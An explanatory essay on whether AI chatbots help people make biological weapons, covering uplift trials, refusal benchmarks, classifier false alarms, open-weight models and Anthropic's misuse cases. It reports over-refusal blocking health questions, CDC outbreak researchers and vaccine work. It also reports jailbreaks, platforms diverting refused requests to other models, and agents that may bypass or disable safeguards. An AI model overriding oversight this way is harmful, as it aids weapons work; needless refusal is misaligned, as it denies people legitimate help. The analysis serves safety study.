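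Results didn't improve steadily from one model to the next. An earlier group that used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than the group that used the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may be due to chance, since each group had only ten people.

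The June results for Mythos 5 go further in the same direction. Anthropic found that the model gave non-specialists significant uplift over an internet-only group in an exercise on chemical weapons. In a separate exercise on biological weapons, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most stages of a plan, but the least on acquiring and producing the agent. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. The lower ratings for acquisition and production fit the sceptics' view that a chatbot helps least with the physical work, although they are the participants' own ratings. Anthropic also describes the non-specialists in the chemical exercise as having doctorates, which makes them very different from the loner whom Amodei fears.

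Anthropic also used Mythos 5 in an earlier round of the crop-disease exercise, which it later repeated with Fable 5.1. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the plans, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team worked without AI, so that figure is an expert guess rather than a measurement. In the later round, the specialists did slightly better, which shows how easily results can change with so few teams.

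Anthropic's overall judgement also depends on the model and the attacker. In its summary for the June release, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic thinks, with some uncertainty, that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. In neither statement did it quantify the help to a beginner with an ordinary budget.

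The company's baseline is also unusual. According to its April document, Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. That makes sense for judging how far AI in general has changed the risk, but it doesn't show whether today's chatbot helps a beginner more than today's search engine, which now has a chatbot built in.

None of these exercises tested beginners doing laboratory work with a 2026 model. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, but such studies are slow. Righetti reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four new frontier models during it. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to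 check whether the quicker tests still predict anything.

Under that schedule, a company might spend months selling a model that is more dangerous than the company realizes. Righetti accepts this if the company can tighten the safeguards later and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The first condition rules out open-weight models, because a developer can't take back files that people have already downloaded. He also wants trials with teams of experts, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. The expert trials may be the more urgent ones, since the 2026 results mostly concern people with doctorates.

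### Real cases

Trials use volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone, so evidence about real attackers would be valuable. In the best-known case, police arrested a physician in Gujarat in 2025 and accused him of trying to extract ricin, a plant poison. An investigator told The New York Times that the physician had asked ChatGPT for advice.

Investigators would need the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT to establish that it gave him any uplift. They could then see what he already knew, whether he had got stuck, and whether an answer from the chatbot solved a problem that an ordinary search hadn't. Even then, they would have to guess how he would have done without the chatbot, because a single case has no control group.

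His case is also a poor test of how much chatbots help beginners, because he had medical training. And ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so even a successful attempt would have shown little about whether a chatbot could help someone start an epidemic.

Known cases are also a skewed sample. Police hear about people who were careless or whom someone reported. They are unlikely to hear about a person who gave up after a chatbot refused to help, or one who wasted a year on a chatbot's bad advice. The first would be evidence that safeguards work, and the second that chatbots are less useful than they look.

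Counting attacks won't settle the question soon either. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database that records 209,706 attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used biological weapons, or about 0.7 a year. If chatbots raised that rate by half, the world would see five or six biological attacks in five years instead of three or four, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

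## Why refusals and filters let dangerous answers through

The developers' case depends on attackers not getting a chatbot's help, however much it could give them. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that US government auditors got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, in tests on subjects other than biology.

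Many dangerous answers don't require a jailbreak, though, because some models answer when asked. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the beginners with chatbots gave no sign of trouble getting dual-use information. Developers can fix some of the causes, such as gaps in a model's training, but nobody can recall model files that people have already downloaded.

### Refusal as a learned habit

Refusal training gives a model only a tendency to decline harmful requests. The same training rewards helpful answers, so a borderline request triggers both a tendency to refuse and a tendency to help. Because a model writes its reply one word at a time, it can start by declining and still go on to help.

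In a conversation about airborne particles that Kevin Esvelt gave to The New York Times, ChatGPT warned him several times, then did a version of the calculation anyway. OpenAI replied that the example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". That may be true, but either the warnings were false alarms or ChatGPT should not have answered. In both cases, its stated assessment of the request didn't control its response.

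Esvelt is an expert who was looking for weaknesses, but ordinary users have also received detailed instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026).

Single conversations are weak evidence of how often this happens. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it systematically by having 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 biology questions. Of these, 249 are requests for knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which the researchers think a model should refuse to give any ordinary user. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and the researchers think a model should answer these only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them.

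The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times. They asked the questions one at a time, without giving the models search tools or attempting jailbreaks. Three other models then judged whether each reply contained the requested information, but not whether it was correct or complete. The results therefore measure how readily a model answers, not how much its answer would help.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the 398 high-risk questions, the highest rate of any model tested. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, had the lowest rate at 5.6%.

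The 96.4% figure could mean that each dangerous question gets through about one time in 28, or that about one question in 28 gets through every time. The second would be worse, because anyone asking one of those questions would get an answer on the first try. The results from Marshall and colleagues look more like the second. A single topic, which they leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the high-risk questions that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

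Because so many models share this gap, the classifiers may well miss the same topic, which would make layered safeguards less effective. But the gap is one of the easier failures to fix, because a developer who knows about the topic can add examples to the refusal training and a rule to the classifier. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, where the benchmark's creators work, proposes narrower tests of such gaps so that developers can close them.

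Refusals that have been fixed in one model can also weaken in the next, because each new model needs its own training. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. In October 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio test several versions of its next flagship model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. That version, which had only its trained refusals as a safeguard, rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading screening. Earlier pre-release models that SecureBio had tested in the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had behaved better.

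SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that task. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. This is a fair point in the developers' favour, since one layer still worked when another was failing, and OpenAI fixed the problem before the public release. But users could not have noticed that one layer had almost stopped working, because the failure was visible only to someone with access to the model without its classifiers.

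### What a filter can see

A filter checks only the text it is given, but a person's questions may be dangerous in combination, even when they are spread over several weeks. Suppose someone phones a hotel on Monday to ask when staff empty the safe, on Wednesday to ask which door the cleaners use, and on Friday to ask when the night porter goes home. If a different clerk takes each call, each can answer a slightly odd question without being careless.

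Invented numbers show how much the separation matters. Say that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that each of ten questions is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one question, the probability that the user is an attacker is still only about three in a million, and no sensible filter would act on that. If the questions are independent, all ten together multiply the odds by

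3¹⁰ = 59,049,

which brings the probability to about one in 18. The evidence was there all along, but in pieces too small for a filter that looks at one message to use. Real questions overlap, so in practice the evidence would build up more slowly. And at one in 18, a system that flagged everyone with this pattern would still be flagging 17 innocent people for each attacker.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four popular chatbots in sustained conversations about other kinds of harm, and roughly one attempt in three ended with the chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. The audit covered the harms that Canada's online safety law addresses, not weapons, for which some companies run special classifiers. The rate therefore doesn't carry over to biology, but it does suggest that a chatbot's first refusal doesn't reliably predict how a longer exchange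 will end.

Developers have responded by checking more than one message at a time. Anthropic's newer classifiers assess each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and its offline monitoring can cover multiple sessions. These are improvements, but neither can help if the user opens a second account that the company fails to connect with the first, or asks half the questions somewhere else.

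### Different products, different limits

The New York Times reported in April 2026 that a new study had found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology questions. The May BioTIER results may fit that description. On 2 July, the researchers retested one leading model from each of four companies, using the same questions and marking.

| Model | High-risk questions refused, May 2026 | Refused on 2 July 2026 |
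|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini rose from last of the four to second within weeks. The model's name hadn't changed, but Google seems to have put a filter around it. None of Gemini's refusals came from such a filter in May, and nearly all of them did in July. Marshall and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5.5 and Grok got worse. The table shows that safeguard scores go out of date quickly. All four companies' models have changed since, so it can't show which chatbot is the most cautious today.

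High refusal rates remain uncommon. In November 2026, a newer model called Beam refused 64.6% of the same high-risk questions, placing second among the 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That ranking depends on which models were included, but a model that answers more than a third of such questions would look weak in most comparisons.

Part of the difference is deliberate. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic told The New York Times that the company had set aggressive thresholds for refusing biology questions, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". Other companies set different thresholds. Steel and colleagues found similar differences in how chatbots handle online harms when they made one request to four of them. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started,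 and ChatGPT fell somewhere in between.

Protection also varies within a single company. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused only 41.1% of the high-risk questions in BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's policy of reserving its strongest protections for its most capable models. The policy makes sense if the smaller model can give little dangerous help, since applying the full set of classifiers to every product would then annoy many more users for little gain. But the policy depends on the company's judgement of how much each model can do.

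A strict chatbot also does less good if people can easily use a permissive one instead. The most permissive model in BioTIER substantively answered 379 of the 398 high-risk questions (95.2%). Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so an attacker who would accept any answer would gain little by trying the others.

An attacker needs correct answers, however, and BioTIER didn't check for accuracy. A permissive model that gives wrong advice may waste an attacker's time. A fairer test of what a strict model achieves is whether other models of similar ability would have answered the same questions. The results on that test are better, though still not good. In July, the four closed models in the table, which run only on computers that their developers control or authorise, together answered about 60% of the high-risk questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the others hadn't.

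Account bans also apply only to one company's services. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Neither those bans nor better filters on Claude would stop another company's chatbot from answering them. Companies can warn each other about dangerous users, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence where appropriate.

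### Sending refused users to an older model

According to Esvelt, Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When The New York Times then asked Claude about the microbe, it refused but suggested continuing with an earlier version, which gave a detailed answer.

Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Anthropic follows the same reasoning with Fable 5, handing flagged requests to the less capable Opus 5.

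Older models also refuse less. In BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of the high-risk questions, compared with 96.4% for Sonnet 4.6. Refusal rates rose from roughly 9–12% in Google's Gemini 2.5 series to about 45–54% in the 3 series, before the July change, and from about 11–26% in OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to 47–73% in the GPT-5 generation. Someone who switches to an older version therefore gets a model that knows somewhat less but is more likely to answer.

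Whether that is a good trade for the public depends on how much less the older model knows. A model from 2023 might produce a plausible answer full of mistakes, but a model only a few months older than the newest one is less reassuring. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than the more advanced Mythos 5 but still more than twice as high as expert virologists. Sanderford's reasoning holds for comparisons between models, but the less dangerous model can still know more practical virology than most virologists.

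Anthropic could fix this with existing methods. A company that runs its own models can put a new classifier in front of an old model or stop offering the old model. The classifier would take computing power, and withdrawing the model would disrupt some customers who have built products around it. Whether to take either step is a business decision, which the company can change as long as the model runs on its own servers.

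### Models that anyone can download

With open-weight models, that freedom ends at release. Users can run the model on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation, and can train it further. Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, and a modest amount of extra training can remove the refusals without erasing that knowledge. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that users can often undo such protections easily and remove the classifiers as well, although the effort required varies and isn't always clear.

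Many open-weight models refuse little to begin with. In BioTIER, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1% of the high-risk questions, and no other open-weight model reached 40%.

For a long time, the main comfort was that open-weight models were well behind closed ones. They are still behind, but the gap has narrowed. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead by around four months. AISI found that, on cybersecurity tasks, two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also trailed the leading closed US models on cybersecurity.

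Skill at cybersecurity may not track knowledge of biology, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap in biology. Anthropic decided in May 2025 that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. If open-weight models were also ten months behind in biology, which is the slow end of AISI's range, they would have matched Opus 4 by about March 2026. Anyone can run open-weight models without Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring or account bans.

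For this reason, some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. If an open-weight model never learned that material, removing its refusals won't reveal it, and developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason a model is safe to release. Stephen Casper, who worked on the 2025 filtering experiment with small language models, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

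Other experiments make the case look less complete. Researchers at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of experimental models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, with no loss of useful abilities. That figure counts only the part of the score above what guessing would earn. If guessing earned 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered one would score 45%. The reduction is useful, but the filtered model keeps two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

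In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. When they left viral proteins out of the training data, the models got worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed about as good with others. The effect was strongest for viruses that infect people, and it grew with model size, up to three billion parameters.

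Researchers then trained the models on the missing data, and the lost performance came back. Larger models cost more to restore, but the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest. That figure excludes the skill required and the work of collecting the right data, and a model that predicts viral proteins well is still far from being a weapon. But a safeguard that $80 of computing can undo will not stop a trained biologist who wants to do harm.

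Maiwald and colleagues' result doesn't refute the earlier one. The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues built did resist retraining, so the durability of filtering evidently depends on the model, the kind of knowledge and the material available for retraining. The results possibly differ because protein sequences are a compact dataset that supplies exactly what a protein model lacks, while a language model has to learn dangerous biology from scattered prose. Nobody has yet shown publicly which case a large, modern open-weight chatbot would resemble.

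Even perfect filtering would leave two gaps. O'Brien's team found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool gives it. It may be able to explain a paper that it could not have recalled on its own. Filtering also does nothing about the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

### Agents that rebuild withheld tools

Some developers of specialised AI tools for biologists limit misuse by approving users individually or by publishing only part of how a tool works. These limits are effective only if the tool is hard to rebuild. Most people would find it hard, because it takes knowledge of both biology and programming.

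The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers, public data and open-source software. Agents may also help users find an unrestricted tool that does the same job, or restore abilities that a developer filtered out of a model, perhaps by training it further. These requests mostly involve ordinary programming, and a chatbot's refusals would be of limited use if an agent treated them as ordinary programming tasks.

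The warning carries some weight because it comes from the industry's own body, whose members sell agents. But the Forum calls its findings preliminary and mostly describes what agents "may" do. In tests by Lee and colleagues, which the Forum cites, agents managed the first steps of choosing and running biological tools, which is much less than rebuilding a tool.

AISI and SecureBio have created an evaluation called ReproBAIT to measure directly how well coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. AISI expects agents to improve at this. It points out in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that if agents can reverse-engineer a closed tool, restricting access to it may not prevent misuse.

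Filters that check one exchange at a time also work less well with agents. The Frontier Model Forum notes that signs of misuse may be spread across the software an agent calls, the code it runs and the data it opens, with nothing alarming in any one exchange. It therefore wants monitoring designed for agents, separate from the kind used for chatbots. For riskier work it suggests extra authorisation, records of what the agent did and human review. Building safeguards into each biological tool is unlikely to be enough, since recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

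The Forum adds that no single organisation can manage these risks. That is true, but it is also convenient for AI companies to say. They control the agent, the one component that interacts with all the others, so they are better placed to see the whole sequence of steps than a university laboratory with one protein model.

### How far engineering can go

Safeguards have improved, at least at the best-defended companies. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. The UK government says the time rose from minutes to several hours, and that protection still varies between companies.

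The fortyfold increase in jailbreaking time is less than it sounds because the starting point was so low. If the first jailbreak took ten minutes, the second took less than seven hours, which is one working day for a skilled tester. An amateur would probably need much longer, and might well give up or lose their account first. But once someone finds a method, others can copy it. Expert hours may also stop being the right measure of difficulty, now that Anthropic's automated attacker can beat the best human attempts in a day or two.

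Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The New York Times in April 2026 that the models' safeguards were "like a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome". Judging by AISI's figures, this seems too harsh for the best systems but about right for many others.

Google's change to Gemini is also encouraging because it shows that at least some companies can block far more dangerous answers without blocking many more harmless ones. Between May and July, Gemini's refusal rate for high-risk questions rose by 28 percentage points, while the rate at which it answered harmless questions stayed within about two points of where it had been. The need to stay useful to scientists therefore can't explain all of the low scores in BioTIER.

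Better engineering could fix much more. Developers can search for topics that their filters miss, test each new model with its outer safeguards switched off, connect suspicious questions across sessions, and add the newer classifiers to older models. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, but companies would have to pay for it with every release.

Some of the other failures have no engineering solution. A company can't filter conversations on a rival's product, take back a file that people have downloaded, or learn a purpose that a user never reveals. Even the strictest closed chatbot mainly delays a determined attacker who can wait for open-weight models to catch up.

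The value of that time depends on what other people do with it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checks outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would still work if every chatbot answered every question. The new US policy on such screening takes full effect 11 months after the White House issued it, which is longer than the four to seven months that AISI and SecureBio estimate open-weight models need to catch up with today's best closed models.

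## Can a filter tell weapons work from ordinary research?

A filter can usually recognise the subject of a question but has far more trouble recognising its purpose, because people who make weapons and people who make vaccines need many of the same facts. Anthropic gives two examples in explaining its filters for Fable 5. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Requests for help with either project would be full of alarming words.

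The purpose may also be missing from the text. A careful attacker leaves it out. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone the way a comic-book villain would. An honest scientist may not know the purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them.

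LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tests whether AI models can refuse hazardous biology tasks without also refusing routine ones. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional ones that look like real research but conceal a biological hazard. The researchers gave the tasks to 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often, so their refusals didn't distinguish between the two. Because the specialists deliberately hid the hazards, the test doesn't show how often models miss requests that are openly hazardous.

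### Five thousand false alarms

Even a very good classifier runs into trouble when attackers are rare. Take a million conversations about biology, each with a different person, and suppose that ten of those people are planning an attack. A classifier catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. (These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) Then

attackers caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

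legitimate users flagged: 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

The classifier stops nine or ten attackers and about 5,000 legitimate users, or roughly 526 legitimate users for each attacker. It classifies more than 99% of conversations correctly, but almost all of its alarms are false.

Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| What changes | Attackers caught | Legitimate users flagged | Flagged per attacker caught |
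|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | 5,000 | 526 |
| The classifier catches every attacker | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| It catches only half of them | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| It wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate users | 9.5 | 500 | 53 |
| It wrongly flags 5% of them | 9.5 | 50,000 | 5,263 |
| 100 of the million are attackers | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| Only one is | 0.95 | 5,000 | 5,263 |

Catching a larger share of attackers barely improves the ratio of true alarms to false ones. A tenfold cut in false alarms improves it tenfold, as does a tenfold rise in the number of attackers. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the classifier could flag only about one legitimate user in 105,000.

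A developer can't adjust these figures separately. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system acts. Raising that threshold flags fewer legitimate users and lets more attackers through. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 5,000 to 500 but also cuts the catch rate from 95% to 70%. The ratio of false alarms to attackers caught improves from 526 to 71, but the developer also lets through two or three more attackers, or one for every 1,800 legitimate users it no longer flags.

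Whether 526 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. If the system switches a student to a slightly weaker model, the student may hardly notice. If a person spends ten minutes reading each flagged conversation, 5,000 of them take about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find nine or ten attackers. If an alarm leads to a closed account or a call to the police, that many false alarms would be intolerable.

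A second check can help a lot if it uses different information. Suppose reviewers look at who each flagged person is and where they work, and they keep 90% of the attackers flagged and clear 99% of the legitimate users. That leaves eight or nine attackers and 50 legitimate users, or about six legitimate users for each attacker. A second classifier applied to the same text would probably do much worse because its mistakes would overlap with the first one's, so the most useful evidence is likely to come from outside the conversation.

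### Five groups of scientists

Anthropic's misuse report contains five cases in which the company had to judge whether real people were doing weapons work or ordinary research. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own products for biological weapons. It did not name the institutions or countries involved. It describes the people as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm, but says that they evaded its regional restrictions and tried in other ways to conceal the purpose of their work.

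In the first case, in May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but according to the application, the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of that combination, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

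Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the model or say whether it answered. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Claude wrote much of the software for later diversions of requests, after the developer presented the work to it as a remedy for over-refusal. Anthropic's filters evidently had as much trouble identifying the purpose of a programming request as that of a biological one.

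In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Such work can help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it can also produce a dangerous virus or cause a laboratory accident. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas. The researcher's data also suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

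The classifier mostly let the other three projects through. In one, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared an account that a reseller had opened. One of them used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, which is useful for vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone make one stronger. Opus 5 is also the weaker model that Fable 5 falls back on for biology. Legitimate biologists may find that reassuring, but it also means that the fallback can do a good deal of a scientist's work.

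The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One built a catalogue of venom components and software to improve on them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the components could also lead to paralysing agents. The other redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, so the classifier let most of this work through.

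Anthropic said it banned the two toxin researchers because they had used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The company could establish their location but not their intentions. If they had been in a permitted country, it would have had to decide whether to ban them on suspicion alone.

To see how common such projects were, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had already singled out these users by institution. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company didn't say how many. The review gives no rate for biology users as a whole, so it can't supply the missing number in the base-rate calculation.

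### What Koblentz would want to know

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, doubts that the cases reveal much about weapons. He told Gounder that all the pathogens involved occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health there, so scientists have good reason to study them. The involvement of a military institute isn't proof of an offensive programme either, since the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that might affect its troops.

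Koblentz would judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of the funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. Little of this appears in a chatbot conversation. An AI company could look up publications and perhaps funding, but intelligence agencies are more likely to know about a secret programme.

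Koblentz accepts that trying to evade Anthropic's controls could be a sign of secrecy, which can be a sign of weapons work. But a scientist whose country is on the excluded list might do the same just to use the best tool. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking help that American and European colleagues already had. The request to keep the toxins vague is harder to explain by the researchers' location, but scientists sometimes hide details from rivals or to protect a patent, so it isn't proof of anything sinister.

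Anthropic found that people who routinely evaded its controls had done significant dual-use research linked to states that worry it, but it did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Klein said of the military institute, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Some readers of the report went further than its evidence allows, including Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed it before publication. He described the cases to Volz as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI.

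Anthropic acted anyway because missing a real weapons project could be far worse than obstructing a legitimate one. That is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but how many depends on how much harm a refusal prevents. Suppose one attacker in 10,000 would have killed a million people, and half of those the filter stops find equally good help elsewhere. Stopping an attacker then saves 50 lives on average, which easily justifies wrongly sending 526 people to a weaker model. But if only one attacker in 100 million would have succeeded, the filter raises about 105,000 false alarms for each life it saves. If a few of those alarms delayed a vaccine or a diagnosis, the filter could cause more deaths than it prevents.

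The cases suggest that the share who go elsewhere is not small. In the first case, the platform's developer had built the switch to another company's model into the product. A refusal still gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, but it may not have stopped the research. Anthropic infers from drafts it saw later that the work on the mosquito-borne virus continued and had gone beyond a funding proposal.

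### The price of caution

According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, a summary that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, which rodents can pass to people. The summary doesn't cover how many researchers this affected, how long it lasted or whether it slowed the response, so it is evidence that the filter stopped the wrong people but not that anyone fell ill as a result.

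The CDC case is still embarrassing because it should have been easy. A government health agency has an obvious reason to ask about a dangerous virus during an outbreak, and its staff can prove where they work. Anthropic's classifier-free version for US government users requires a high security clearance, which many outbreak responders presumably don't have and wouldn't otherwise need.

There is much better evidence about ordinary users. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, put 500 common health questions to Fable 5 in the days after its launch in June 2026. The filter diverted 243 of them (48.6%) to an older model, at that time Opus 4.8. It diverted questions about cancer most often (88.9%), followed by reproductive health (79.3%) and infectious disease (68.0%).

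The filter seems to have reacted to vocabulary and phrasing. It diverted 95% of questions containing the word "survive" and 90% of those containing "cancer". It also diverted 63.1% of questions about a patient's outlook, but none about treatment. A newly diagnosed person may well ask about survival first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 diverted questions, so the subject matter didn't require such caution. However, this doesn't prove that Gemini could spot a dangerous question.

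The people who asked would normally have received an answer from a different model than the one they had chosen, so the harm to each was probably small. But if the classifier in the base-rate example diverted legitimate users at that rate, it would stop about 486,000 of them, or about 51,000 for each attacker caught. Anthropic's August update later cut biology diversions by about 85%. If that reduction were even across topics, the rate on these health questions would fall to roughly one in 14. The true rate is probably lower, because the company concentrated on everyday health and education.

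Professional scientists gained much less from the update. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is one scientist's account of using several chatbots while working on a vaccine for Nigerian strains of Lassa virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever found in West Africa. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help, while DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, provided it. One account can't show how common this is, but it does show a legitimate user turning to a more permissive model after a refusal, as the operator of the covert platform did.

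Companies know that refusals can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the company's models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. SecureBio describes the choice as one between refusing a lot, which hinders clinicians, students and researchers, and refusing very little, which means trusting people to act in good faith.

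### Would checking people work better?

Anthropic concludes from the five cases that it can offer its models' most advanced biological abilities safely only through programmes for trusted users. A classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, so the company wants to know who is asking and where they work, and to keep enough records to detect misuse.

In the base-rate example, suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 legitimate users whom the filter wrongly flags are professional scientists who can prove it. If the company exempts them, false alarms drop from 526 to about 105 for each attacker caught, and the filter catches as many attackers as before. But if one of the ten attackers is also a professional scientist and passes the check, that person gets the fullest answers with the least interference, and their training may also make them the most dangerous of the ten.

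That possibility matters because all five of Anthropic's cases involved working scientists. Several had a credible institution or state funding behind them, and a reviewer who asked only whether the applicant was a real biologist with a real project might have approved them. Their location and affiliations would have counted against them. So a reviewer deciding on trusted access still has to guess at a person's intentions, but from their CV, employer and country, which are often better evidence than a question put to a chatbot.

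At present, the company that sells the model also checks its customers, as Anthropic does through its Life Sciences Verification Program. A company can confirm a customer's employer and read a list of their publications, but it is less able to find out whether a foreign institute has a secret military sponsor. It also earns money from the customers it approves. A university or professional body could vouch for its members, though it might know little about what they do with a chatbot at home.

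Such a scheme works badly for students, who often have no publications or job title and are by definition close to the novices the safeguards are meant to stop. Ordinary schoolwork now mostly gets through Fable's filter, so the problem mainly affects graduate students and others moving into sensitive fields. Their supervisors could apply on their behalf and take some responsibility for how they use the model, but this wouldn't help people teaching themselves biology, who have no supervisor.

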